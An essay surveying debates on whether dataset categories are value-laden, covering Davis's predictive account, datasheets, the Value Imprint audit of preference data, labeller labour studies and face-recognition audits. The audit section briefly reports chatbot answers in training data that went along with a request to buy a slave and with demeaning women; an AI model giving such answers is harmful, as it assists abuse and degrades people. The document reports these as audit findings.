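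Ahn replies that child abuse was a moral category from the start, and that a father's concern for families improved the scientific study of autism. Brigandt replies more generally, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, that philosophers should give up the term "natural kinds" because it obscures the influence of human interests, and because many kinds result from social processes for which people are responsible. This argument is persuasive for race, gender and psychiatric diagnoses, which are among Brigandt's subjects, but much less so for gold.

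In giving these warnings, Khalidi and Griffiths also implicitly concede that values already shape many of the categories scientists use. They argue about how scientists should classify, whereas the claim that every taxonomy is political is about how people do classify.

Franklin-Hall tries to keep most of the objectivity of natural kinds without realism. On her account, natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks": categories that serve us well and would also serve agents with a wide range of other aims and abilities. Suppose a jeweller wants a metal that does not tarnish, an electrician wants one that conducts electricity, and a dentist wants one that is safe in the mouth. Their purposes differ, but all three need to distinguish gold from other yellow metals. Franklin-Hall compares the way different purposes lead to the same category to liquid flowing towards the neck of a bottle.

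She argues that such categories exist because of how causes work in our universe. Many properties occur together in the same things, and those things play many roles in the systems they belong to. A universe without these regularities might have no bottlenecks.

Franklin-Hall calls the account anti-realist because the range of agents that count is ultimately relative to us. But it depends on us less than some rival theories do. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that we, not nature, set the purposes of inquiry. Franklin-Hall considers what could follow if those purposes include practical ones. Suppose humans were much cleverer, and the present classification of particles then made it easy for anyone to build terrible weapons. Such a theory might imply that a safer classification was better, and therefore that the natural kinds of physics were different. If a category must serve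 many kinds of agent, the fears of one community should count for less.

Categories can be bottlenecks to different degrees, which is useful for judging the ones in a dataset. "Apple" would suit a grower, a botanist and a cook. The race category "Others" in the face dataset UTKFace suits few people besides someone who has to assign every face to a category. It groups people only by what they are not, so it supports few further conclusions about them.

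The argument from kinds counts mainly against the claim that every classification is underdetermined, since the facts rule out some groupings and strongly favour others. It also counts against calling a category value-laden, to the extent that the category serves almost any inquirer. But a natural category can still become political in the strict sense. A genetic disease may be as real a kind as any in biology, yet an insurer that refuses to cover anyone who has it affects their standing in a way they could reasonably dispute.

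### Categories judged by what they predict

The blogger Scott Alexander begins his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (as read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) by arguing that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish, even if they had known all about genetics. On this view, people draw boundaries to suit their purposes, and other people's boundaries are not errors.

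Some boundaries are still better than others. A commenter in the online discussion *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others* defends Alexander by pointing out that his essay never calls the choice completely arbitrary. An opponent in the same discussion mentions the nine *graha* of ancient Hindu astronomy: the Sun, the Moon, the five planets visible to the naked eye, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. These were the moving points whose positions astronomers had to predict, and eclipses happen when the Moon is near one of the crossing points. The opponent objects that such a list is less likely to lead anyone to a common explanation of its members.

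The blogger Zack Davis wrote the fullest answer to Alexander in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). Davis agrees that no single set of boundaries is the true one, but argues that a category has to capture some statistical structure in the world, so that knowing a few things about an item helps people predict other things about it. By this standard, the *graha* are a sound category for someone who wants to predict eclipses.

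Davis gives a numerical example. Suppose things come in two equally common groups, and each thing has three measurements. The measurements are close to 1, 2 and 3 in one group, whose members people call Foos, and close to 2, 4 and 6 in the other. Someone then decides to call both groups Foos and says nothing is lost, because when they see a first measurement of 2, they will say "Foo" and still predict 4 and 6. Davis answers that this person is predicting from the old groups, not the new category. Anyone who knew only that a thing was a Foo in the new sense would predict the average second and third measurements, 3 and 4.5, which are wrong for both groups.

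A defender of Alexander may reply that values still draw the boundaries, because people's values decide which similarities matter. Davis responds by distinguishing two kinds of preference. A person may care about a model's performance "against specific real-world data", even if someone with other values would want to predict different data. Or a person may care about "features of the model itself", such as where a boundary falls.

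Someone who cares about prediction ranks sets of categories by how well people can use them to predict chosen facts, and their values enter only through the choice of facts. Someone who cares about the categories themselves ranks the sets directly, regardless of how well people can predict from them. Davis accepts only the choice of facts to predict as a proper way for values to influence a category.

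For example, a mapmaker may leave mountains off a political map because its readers want to know about borders. But leaving Mount Everest off a map of physical features because the mapmaker's sister died climbing it would not serve that map's readers. Similarly, "poison" reflects human interests because it groups chemicals by what they do to people. Chemists can use the category to predict whether people can safely swallow a pill, but a chemist who says a pill is not poison because the manufacturer might sue is not using it that way.

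**What a bad category costs.** Davis measures the damage in an example about job titles. Imagine that a third of all jobs have high pay, much authority, complex work and an impressive title, and that the other two-thirds have none of these. Job-seekers can see only the title, but it tells them everything else. Then employers give half of the poor jobs an impressive title and change nothing else about them. The information that a title carries about pay is

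I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title),

where H is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Before the change, all three terms on the right are about 0.918, so a title carries 0.918 bits about pay. Afterwards, the three possible combinations of pay and title are equally common, H(pay, title) rises to 1.585, and the title carries only about 0.252 bits. A job-seeker who sees the title "Vice President" could once be sure of high pay, and now has an even chance of it.

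In a sequel, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), Davis asks why anyone would want a category that predicts badly. In Davis's example, an engineer programs a machine to sort "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium, from "rubes", which are red cubes without vanadium. Davis scores a set of categories by the average squared error when people use it to predict an object's colour, shape and vanadium content. Without categories, the error is 13.63. Sorting by the natural groups reduces it to 1.38, while sorting by an oddly shaped boundary that puts some other objects among the bleggs reduces it only to 4.12.

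The factory pays its supplier two dollars for a blegg and one for a rube, based on the machine's reports. The engineer has a reason to use the odd boundary if they secretly own part of the supplier, because the machine then reports more bleggs. The factory overpays, and its drills wear out on cubes. Davis describes a scale from reporting whatever is most accurate to reporting whatever pays most, and considers anything other than pure accuracy at least partly deceptive.

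A reader objected that nobody is deceived if the engineer announces the new definition. Davis had anticipated this with a case about gold. A dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. The dealer may be lying to a customer who expects such lies, or may openly define "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. The customer has the same metal, receipt and expectations in both cases, so Davis sees no practical difference. The objection still has some force, because an announced definition gives the customer a fixed rule to reason with, while a liar can misreport any bar.

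Social categories are harder for Davis's theory to explain. Other readers pointed out that money, marriages and mortgages did not exist until people created them, so those categories had no earlier structure to capture. Davis has acknowledged that the theory becomes more complicated when people need to agree on a category to coordinate, or when a description changes the thing it describes. The first complication applies to Winograd's bookkeeping, whose categories let people predict what others will do partly because everyone has agreed to use them.

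Davis later explained, in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, that the 2019 essay was an unattributed reply to Alexander and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay grew out of an argument about transgender people. Davis holds that claims such as "trans women are women" need evidence and cannot be made true by definition. Alexander had defended defining trans people as their preferred gender. He added a clarification to the 2014 essay in December 2019.

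One reader of the thread replied that people who want others to treat them as women are a real group, and asked what was wrong with having a name for it. Davis accepted this use of "women" wherever it causes no important confusion, just as "water" sometimes includes ice. The remaining disagreement was largely about which meaning people should assume by default and whether they may ask for another.

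Philosophy of language can't settle that, and the sequel makes a similar point about meat. If people disagree about whether a plant-based substitute is meat because some care about taste and others about texture, Davis's theory favours neither side. Animal advocates have a moral reason to want a broad definition, and farmers have a financial reason to want a narrow one, since whoever sets the usual meaning of a word influences what people buy. Davis allows that a broad definition might be right if it prevented enough suffering, although people would then make worse predictions about what is on their plate.

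If the argument from prediction is right, the makers of a category are not free to fit it to any value they prefer. Categories are still value-laden to the extent that people's aims determine what they want to predict, and Suchman's question about whose aims those are applies here too. Classification can also be political in the strict sense, because people can reasonably dispute who controls a word that affects their standing or income.

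Davis's standard, however, turns some complaints about datasets into questions of accuracy. ImageNet's label "kleptomaniac" fails because a photograph does not help anyone predict whether the person in it steals. Someone can agree with Crawford and Paglen about that label without believing that every taxonomy is political.

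## The view that values should be stated, documented and audited

Many scholars accept part of both views. They think values enter classification, and that some do good and others do harm. They therefore think whoever makes a set of categories should say what it is for, record the choices behind it and let other people check the result. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, warns that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking one, and advises teams to discuss hard questions and show their work to other readers before publishing. A person can hold this view and still think every taxonomy is political. Crawford, who thinks so, helped write the proposal for datasheets.

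### Judging a classification by its purpose

The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Marc Ereshefsky propose two tests for a classification. It has to achieve the scientific, practical or moral aim that its makers set for it, and it has to do so because of some feature of the world, which people in the field that uses it can explain with evidence. Under their "grounded functionality account", a classification that passes both tests picks out natural kinds.

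Biologists, for instance, disagree about what a species is. Some define it as a set of populations that breed with one another and not with outsiders, others as the smallest recognisable group with a shared line of descent. The second definition yields 48% more species on average. It raised the count of birds of paradise in Australasia from about 40 to about 90, and the count of bird species found only in Mexico from 101 to 249.

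Some conservation biologists reject the finer definition of a species for their own work. It divides animals into smaller populations, more of which count as threatened, while the money for protecting them stays the same. They also fear that the public would lose interest if many more species were called threatened. Malaria researchers have reason to prefer the finer definition, because it splits two recognised species of mosquito into seven, which differ in how far they carry the parasite and how often they bite people. Both sides accept that the finer groups exist and choose between the definitions according to whether they want to protect wildlife or prevent disease.

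The malaria case is more convincing than the bird case. The finer groups help health workers predict which mosquitoes will spread disease, so even Davis could accept them. A shorter list of species does not reduce the number of birds at risk, and a critic could accuse the conservationists of choosing the definition that makes their target easier to meet.

The second test rules out categories that work only because someone has decreed that they will. Many plant scientists want the law to treat gene-edited organisms separately from genetically modified ones, because gene-edited organisms contain no genes from other species and could have arisen by natural mutation. The separation would achieve the scientists' aim by sparing them permits and attracting money from industry, but only because the law would treat the two groups differently. On this account, the two groups are therefore not distinct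 natural kinds.

Someone could apply both tests to a dataset such as UTKFace. Its category "Others" passes the first test if the aim is to give every face a race label, but it fails the second because a category for leftovers would achieve that aim whatever the faces were like.

Neither test settles whose aim should count. Reydon and Ereshefsky assume that researchers' aims reflect democratic debate and the values of the people affected, which excludes projects such as eugenics. They treat researchers who disagree about aims as running separate programmes, and assess each programme by its own goal. This avoids the dispute that concerned Suchman. The tests could show that an office message system gives managers what they want, but not whether employees should have to put up with it.

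Brigandt argues that a moral or political aim may influence a category as long as the aim is legitimate. Psychiatric diagnoses show why people need to state their aims before they can argue about them. A broad diagnosis gives more people a right to treatment but also exposes more people to the stigma of a mental disorder. Drug companies may also prefer a broad diagnosis because it sells more drugs. A critic who thinks this commercial interest has inflated the diagnosis of major depression first has to identify that interest. Brigandt adds that patients and others affected by a classification should have a say in it.

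Brigandt also answers Khalidi, who fears that practical aims lead scientists away from the causes of things. Brigandt argues that nobody can improve people's health without knowing what makes them ill, so researchers with that aim have reason to look for real causes. This reply is convincing when the aim is to change something in the world, but less so when the aim is to express disapproval, because a category can do that without tracking any cause. Khalidi suspects that this was the aim of Wisconsin's "Cocaine Mom" law.

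### A father's objection to the theory of autism

Ahn presents the history of infantile autism as a case in which a moral concern improved a category. The child psychiatrist Leo Kanner described the condition in 1943, in eleven children who were extremely withdrawn and anxious to keep everything the same. By 1949 he was blaming cold and mechanical parenting. The child development specialist Bruno Bettelheim later popularised the idea of the "refrigerator mother", and professionals and acquaintances asked parents why they hated their child.

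Bernard Rimland, a research psychologist whose son was diagnosed with autism, thought the theory that unloving mothers caused the condition was heartless as well as wrong, and said so in a 1964 book that reviewed the published cases. The cases fitted a biological cause better. Autistic children behaved unusually from birth, and more boys than girls had the condition. Psychiatrists had interpreted a child's withdrawal as a retreat from an unloving mother, but in experiments, young animals with indifferent mothers kept trying to get their attention.

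Rimland also wrote a checklist for parents, with questions about specific symptoms instead of abstractions such as "emotional withdrawal". The score was the number of answers that pointed to autism minus the number that pointed to something else, such as childhood schizophrenia. Parents posted the forms back, some with symptoms that practitioners had not recognised. Rimland scored the forms for free and used the parents' letters to improve the questions. The institute he founded eventually analysed more than 40,000 cases. In 1949 Kanner did not expect that anyone would ever have to separate autism from schizophrenia. The standard American psychiatric manual separated them in 1980, using a working definition from Rimland and other parents.

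Ahn considers three objections. The first is that Rimland's values only led him to choose the topic, and that evidence then decided between the theories. Ahn replies that concern for the parents also changed how Rimland interpreted existing data, by making him doubt an assumption that other psychiatrists shared. Besides, scientists can choose only among theories somebody has thought of, so a prejudice everyone holds can survive even a fair comparison. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because sympathy for the parents would not have made the biological theory correct if the children had behaved normally until their parents neglected them.

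Another worry is wishful thinking. Studies that drug companies pay for tend to favour the companies' drugs, and a father who wants to clear parents of blame might be no more reliable. Ahn answers with research on divorce by Abigail Stewart and colleagues, who looked for benefits as well as harms. Contrary to their hopes, they found that some children became very anxious during their fathers' regular visits. On further analysis, they found that these children expected their parents to fight when they met, as they had before the divorce, and they advised such parents to make visits less regular. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, on whom Ahn relies, writes that the researchers kept analysing such findings "in the hope of explaining them away". A sceptic may find that less reassuring than Ahn does, although the team did report the result.

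The last objection is that researchers can remove values by measuring something neutral. Instead of calling a boy violent, they can report that he scored 84 on a scale of physical assertiveness. Ahn replies that somebody still had to decide what the scale would count, and that the number makes this decision harder to see. If Ahn is right, people who design scales or sets of labels should write down what they decided and why.

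### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea for doing this from electronics. Even a simple component such as a capacitor comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset should have one too, and drew up questions for seven stages of its life:

1. **Motivation.** Why did somebody create the dataset, and who paid for it?
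2. **Composition.** What is each item, and does it have a label? Does the dataset identify groups of people, for example by age or gender, and how?
3. **Collection.** Did the makers observe the information directly, ask people for it or infer it? Did those people consent, and can they change their minds?
4. **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling.** What did the makers change or remove, and did they keep the raw data?
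5. **Uses.** Could anything about the dataset lead to unfair treatment? Are there tasks for which nobody should use it?
6. **Distribution.** Who can have the dataset, and under what licence?
7. **Maintenance.** Who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions?

Dataset makers should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They should answer by hand instead of using a program, because the questions are meant to make them think. Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the final version spreads them over the seven stages. On advice from lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also changed the form to ask for facts relevant to legal compliance instead of asking whether the dataset complies.

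Gebru and colleagues do not claim that a datasheet proves what a dataset contains. They also warn that a dataset's makers cannot foresee every use of it, and that answering the datasheet's questions candidly may expose a company to legal risk.

The example in "Datasheets for Datasets" shows that a datasheet can reveal important facts about a dataset and still have gaps. It covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs for research on face recognition. The people in it are 77.5% male and 83.5% white, which is a clear warning to anyone who wants software that works equally well for everybody. However, the datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The answer to a question about sensitive data, such as data that reveals racial origin, is that nothing is confidential because it all came from news stories, although the same datasheet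 reports race, as judged by online workers. The percentages for the workers' three races, White, Black and Asian, add up to 100%, and the datasheet does not explain how anyone else was classified.

The comparison with electronics is weakest here. International committees have agreed how to test a capacitor, so two laboratories that measure the same one should get the same result, but no committee has settled how many races or genders to distinguish in labels.

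### A datasheet for an invented dataset

Imagine that a maker of shop cameras compiles StreetFaces, a set of 20,000 photographs with gender labels. A short datasheet might read as follows.

| Question | Answer | Does it expose a disputed choice? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dataset for? | To train cameras that count the men and women who enter a shop | Yes. Some customers would object to the counting itself |
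| How many items are there? | 20,000 photographs, each of a different person | No |
| Does each item have a label? | Yes, "female" or "male" | Yes. No other label is possible |
| How did the makers get the labels? | Three online workers looked at each face and chose one of the two labels | Yes. The label records how a person looks to strangers, not what that person would say |
| Did the makers remove anything? | Yes, 900 photographs on which the workers disagreed | Yes. The people whom the two categories fit worst have disappeared |
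| Did the people consent? | No. The photographs came from a public website | Yes, but the dispute is about consent and not about categories |
| Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Deciding who may enter a changing room | Yes. The makers expect some labels to be wrong in ways that matter |
| How can people get it? | As a free download for research | No |
| Who maintains it? | The company's data team | No |

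The question about removals is the most revealing. Without it, a buyer might test the cameras on the remaining photographs, find them nearly always right, and never learn that the company had deleted the hard cases, perhaps as routine cleaning.

A less thoughtful team could answer every question truthfully and reveal much less. It could answer "Does each item have a label?" with "Yes, gender", and people who have never doubted that there are two genders might see nothing to add. No standard question covers which other categories the makers considered and why they rejected them. Adding one would take little effort and would draw attention to the choice that critics of such datasets dispute.

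### Data statements and provenance records

Labels for text depend on who wrote the text and who judged it. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, were concerned that developers use language from some groups of people to build technology for others. They proposed the data statement, a form in which the makers of a language dataset record which texts they included, why they chose them, and which variety of a language the texts represent. The makers also describe the people who produced the data, including the labellers, whose native language or social class may affect their judgements. For example, if the people labelling comments for a toxicity filter don't know a dialect, they may mark friendly teasing in it as abuse, and the filter will learn to do the same. For StreetFaces, a similar record would show readers who the three workers were.

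In the later paper *Data Statements From Technical Concept to Community Practice*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman worked on improving the form and getting more people to use it.

Provenance needs a record separate from the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues did not design for tracking it. Tracking becomes difficult when developers build new datasets out of old ones. Suppose somebody merges three question-and-answer datasets, one of which forbids commercial use, and publishes the result under a permissive licence. A company that reads only the new licence and uses the data in a product will unknowingly violate the original restriction. The Data Provenance Initiative, a collaboration of researchers, has traced many of the text datasets used to fine-tune language models back to their sources, creators and licences.

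These records mostly settle questions of fact, but they can also help in disputes about categories if they cover the labels as well as the items. A provenance record for ImageNet's labels would have shown that they came from WordNet, and might have prompted someone to ask why a dictionary's words for people should be used to label photographs.

### The steps of a data audit

Documentation contains what a dataset's makers know and choose to disclose, and an audit lets someone else check it. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined which human values are contained in datasets that developers use to train chatbots to give the answers people prefer. The main one was a public dataset from Anthropic, in which workers had compared pairs of answers and chosen the more helpful and harmless one.

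An auditor first needs a standard. For StreetFaces, the standard might be that 98 labels in 100 match what the people in the photographs say about themselves. Obi and colleagues counted how often each value occurs and judged that some are too rare, but they did not say how often would be enough.

The next step is to draw a sample, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of conversations. The team chose 6,501 examples at random from the Anthropic dataset. If they had picked suspicious ones, they would have found more faults but could not have said how common faults were in the whole dataset.

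The auditor then needs a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules for applying them. To build theirs, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for "human value". They collected 2,361 articles and discarded duplicates, papers they could not get, items that were not research and 1,623 articles they considered irrelevant to AI, which left 120. They labelled each article with the one value it mainly discussed and grouped these values into seven categories, such as "Duty/Accountability" and "Well-being/Peace".

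Several coders have to apply the scheme in the same way, or the counts will depend on who did the counting. After practising together, the five coders independently labelled the same 200 examples. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often the coders disagreed, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The team scored 0.85. If the 200 examples had the same mix of values as the whole sample, two coders labelling at random would agree about 25% of the time, and a score of 0.85 would mean the team's coders agreed about 89% of the time.

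A high agreement score shows that trained people can use the categories consistently, but the categories may still be poor ones. Three workers might agree on almost every face in StreetFaces simply because the form offers them only two options.

"Information Seeking" accounted for 37% of the examples and "Wisdom/Knowledge" for 31%. Justice and the rights of people and animals came last, with 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole Anthropic dataset and two others, one from OpenAI and one with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. People who checked 500 of the results agreed with the classifier 84% of the time. Justice and rights came last in all three datasets, with as little as 0.04% in OpenAI's.

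These figures seem to reflect what people asked about more than which values the workers rewarded. In the Anthropic dataset, the answers that workers chose and the ones they rejected had almost identical values: 33.84% and 33.71% for wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% in both cases for justice and rights. Training a model on such pairs teaches it the difference between the two answers, and by this measure there was hardly any. The coders had labelled whole exchanges, so the label often followed the user's request. In one exchange labelled justice and rights, a user asks how to buy a slave and the chatbot only asks whether the user is sure. The classifier also read no more than 128 tokens of each conversation, so in long ones it may have seen only the part that both versions share.

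Other findings do not depend on the percentages. The coders found bad answers that workers had marked as the better ones. In one case, a user wanted to make society less beneficial to women, and the chatbot joined in by suggesting a silly new word for them.

The last step is to correct the data. A developer can easily fix that answer by deleting the pair or reversing the choice. For the shortage of justice and rights, Obi and colleagues recommend adding more varied examples in greater numbers, and setting minimum levels of relevant values for models in fields such as medicine. They did not train a model on corrected data, so their audit could not show whether these remedies would work.

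### The regress objection

Anyone who audits categories must use a taxonomy to do it. If every taxonomy favours some point of view, the auditor's does too, and someone would have to audit it using another. Ciston admits something similar about advice on datasets, since field guides also teach their readers "particular ways of looking at the world".

*Value Imprint* is open to this objection, as Obi and colleagues partly acknowledge. They call their taxonomy mainly Western and say the same data might look different under another one. Some differences would be large. The five smallest categories, from duty to justice, make up 32% of the hand-labelled examples. Combined under a single heading such as "concern for others", they would have ranked second, ahead of wisdom and knowledge. These values rank low partly because the taxonomy divides them into five categories.

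It is also debatable whether seeking information is a value at all. The team compared its scheme with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which includes self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and judged the theory too general for auditing AI. An auditor who used Schwartz's list would have to reclassify more than a third of the examples. Someone who asks where to get a flu vaccination might then count as valuing security or health, and the audit's main finding could disappear.

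Defenders of audits can reply that people can dispute a standard only if they can see it. Because Obi and colleagues published their categories and counts, a reader can merge the five small categories and see the ranking change. Nobody outside a company can run a similar check on its private filter for choosing which web pages are good enough to train on. Brigandt's argument about aims supports this reply, because people who disagree about a purpose cannot negotiate until somebody has stated it.

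The regress is also less of a problem for some audits than for others. Checking whether a dataset contains duplicates, whether a licence permits commercial use, or whether a picture shows a greyhound relies on categories that hardly anyone in these debates disputes. An audit can stop at any standard that the parties to a dispute already share. They may share no standard for values, race or gender, in which case the auditor's report becomes another position in the argument, although it presents the evidence behind it.

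Visibility is a limited safeguard. South Africa printed its definitions of race in an act of parliament and let people appeal, but appeals were slow and expensive, and few people succeeded in getting reclassified. A woman whom the StreetFaces cameras count as a man could learn from the datasheet that the cameras were trained on three strangers' guesses, but to get anything changed, she would also need someone at the company who has to listen to her.

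## The view that auditing data is the wrong remedy

Some critics object that auditing data does not change who holds power, and think reform should start with the people who commission and make datasets. Others would test the finished model's behavior instead of the data.

### Who decides what a label means

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies that label pictures for clients and interviewed 24 people, including labellers, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The researchers found that labellers had little room to express their own prejudices, which earlier research had often blamed for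 biased labels.

A client sent the Sofia company pictures of the kind people keep on their phones and emailed instructions for labelling them to train face recognition. Workers had to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, put it in an age band, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where the workers came from. Yet the labeller who managed the project called it easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. When workers were unsure, they asked the client, and the company's founder said they "usually obey everything that they say".

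In an opposite case, a possible client asked workers at the Buenos Aires company to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and to devise the categories themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups and SUVs, and wondered whether ambulances needed a separate category. Several worried that they did not know what the client expected, and a quality analyst explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most. Rival companies were labelling the same video, hoping to win the contract, so being free to choose the categories did not make the workers independent of the client.

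Miceli and colleagues interpret these cases through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as natural. This interpretation fits the list of ethnicities well but is harder to test in general, because a worker who objects to a label and a worker who finds it obvious can both count as evidence of imposition. Some labels may just be obvious, as "bus" usually is. The researchers also interviewed the Sofia workers in English, which many spoke only moderately well, and they acknowledge that some people oversimplified their answers.

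### What labellers could contest

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) looked at a harsher part of the industry. They studied three online platforms that give small labelling tasks to people in Venezuela, as well as the Buenos Aires company. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 people.

On all three platforms, workers chose from a fixed list of labels and could not change it or suggest additions. One task asked them to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and "Ambiguous". Many workers said these American categories made little sense to them. One worker described a task on hateful posts in which the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently.

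The platforms also measured accuracy in a way that discouraged disagreement. Their software gave workers the same item twice to check for consistency, and compared their answers with existing labels. It apparently also compared workers' answers with each other and treated the most common one as correct. Workers with low scores could lose access to a task or to the whole platform. They could withdraw their earnings only after reaching a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before that lost the money. Workers earned about $20 a week on average, and they put the Venezuelan minimum wage at the time at about $1 a month. One man never learned why his account had stopped working, and said that asking in the platform's chat channel could also get a person banned.

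Workers had more success contesting their conditions than the categories they applied, though one platform let them comment on some tasks. In Buenos Aires they organised and won fixed salaries and benefits. In Venezuela they used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn one another about faulty tasks, and wrote Spanish guides to instructions available only in English or in poor translation. The guides helped people keep their accounts, partly by teaching them to give the answers the platform expected. Miceli and Posada found many of their Venezuelan interviewees through such groups, so people who worked alone may have had different experiences.

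Auditors often use agreement between labellers as a sign of quality. Labels from these platforms would probably show high agreement, since the platforms penalised people who disagreed. An auditor with only the labels could not tell whether the workers had agreed with one another or had all learned to please the client.

### The reasons that disclosures omit

In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because its software did not recognise their names as real. An engineer might call the data biased and add more Indigenous names to the training set. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) agree that the data were a problem, but object that this repair does not address who decides what a real name is, or whether Facebook needs a rule about real names at all. Ciston likewise writes that technical methods can correct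 a fault or improve accuracy without fixing the structural problem behind it.

Miceli and colleagues make a similar complaint about datasheets, which may list the races in a dataset without explaining how anyone matched a face to a race. They fear that a list without this explanation could even make the categories seem more natural.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) extends the criticism to the laws in California and the European Union that require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why the material was included or how anyone could contest it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests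 that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites that belong to institutions. A company can truthfully report that it used public web pages without disclosing how its crawler chose them.

Orr also objects to how developers write documentation. They build datasets by trial and error, then describe the work as a tidy series of steps. Readers cannot see that a decision might have gone another way, so they have no reason to dispute it. Requiring more detail of the same kind would not solve this problem.

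The reasons behind a dataset, however, are harder to check than its contents. Anyone with access can count the pages in English, but only the company knows why its crawler favoured them, and it may offer a flattering explanation. Miceli and colleagues spent weeks in offices to learn how labelling decisions were made, which few auditors can do. A dated record of each decision and the alternatives rejected would be more useful than an explanation written at the end, although a company could still leave out its real motives.

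### What the critics of power want instead

None of these critics wants to abolish documentation. Miceli and colleagues proposed in 2020 that it should record whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the taxonomy, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. Clients would have to supply much of this information, since they write the instructions.

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, asked data workers what they would want written down. The project lasted two and a half years and included 33 interviews and five design workshops with the company in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia that now used workers in Syria. The workers wanted to know:

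- who the client was, and what product the data would help to build
- where the data came from, and whether they would see violent or offensive material
- how difficult the work was, what it paid and how many people would share the money
- how the instructions had changed, and who had changed them
- how their own comments could reach the client.

Some also wanted clients to promise in writing not to use personal data for harmful purposes.

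The project showed that such records can easily end up serving the client. The Buenos Aires company had set up a wiki to train its workers and help them develop their careers, but its staff soon spent a lot of time adding what clients wanted to see. One team leader asked, "who am I doing this for?" Some workers could not open the pages because clients wanted the details kept confidential. In the workshops with the Syrian workers, pay was a more urgent concern than any form. The company divided a client's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and the workers had no say in how many people joined.

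Miceli and Posada therefore recommend changing the work itself. They want clients to pay workers better, explain what the data are for and let workers question instructions without fear of a ban. They argue that clients would benefit too, because the engineers they interviewed got better data from companies with stable teams than from cheaper platforms.

Other researchers have tried giving more control to people who know the subject. D'Ignazio, Suárez Val and Suresh (2026) worked with journalists and activists to label news stories about gender-related violence in several languages, using workshops and repeated rounds of revision. The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to research their own industry for two to four months each. It recruits members of unions, workers' councils or similar groups. They can probably speak more freely than a Venezuelan worker who fears a ban.

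Defenders of data audits can reply that labellers do not necessarily speak for the people they label. The workers in Sofia did not object to the seven ethnicities, and better pay might not have changed that. The people in the photographs might have objected, but they may not have known that anyone was labelling them. An audit of the labels could at least bring the list to someone who would dispute it.

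Defenders of auditing can also reply that people need facts before they can challenge a company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argues in *Policy Questions Blog 1* that minimal information about data sources is not enough for full accountability but is necessary for other kinds of regulation to work. Miceli and colleagues could accept this, since their own studies are a form of disclosure. They hope that a written record of poor pay and conditions will help workers contest them.

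### Testing the model instead

Outsiders can audit a model without access to private data, so they can run the same test on competing products. A model audit also measures what reaches people. The best-known example began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe through commercial services that classify faces as male or female. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, the service Face++ misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

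Buolamwini and Gebru had named the three companies they tested: IBM, Microsoft and Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the companies' services again to see whether the publicity had made a difference. All three had released updates within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, with the largest fall at Face++, from 34.5% to 4.1%. Overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

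Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%, with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. This suggests that being named in the first audit led the other companies to act. The comparison doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on the same photographs before, and they may also have been improving. But Amazon's results after an audit had named it support the explanation. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit that used pictures of celebrities, found that Amazon's error rates for gender differed by only 0.50 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups.

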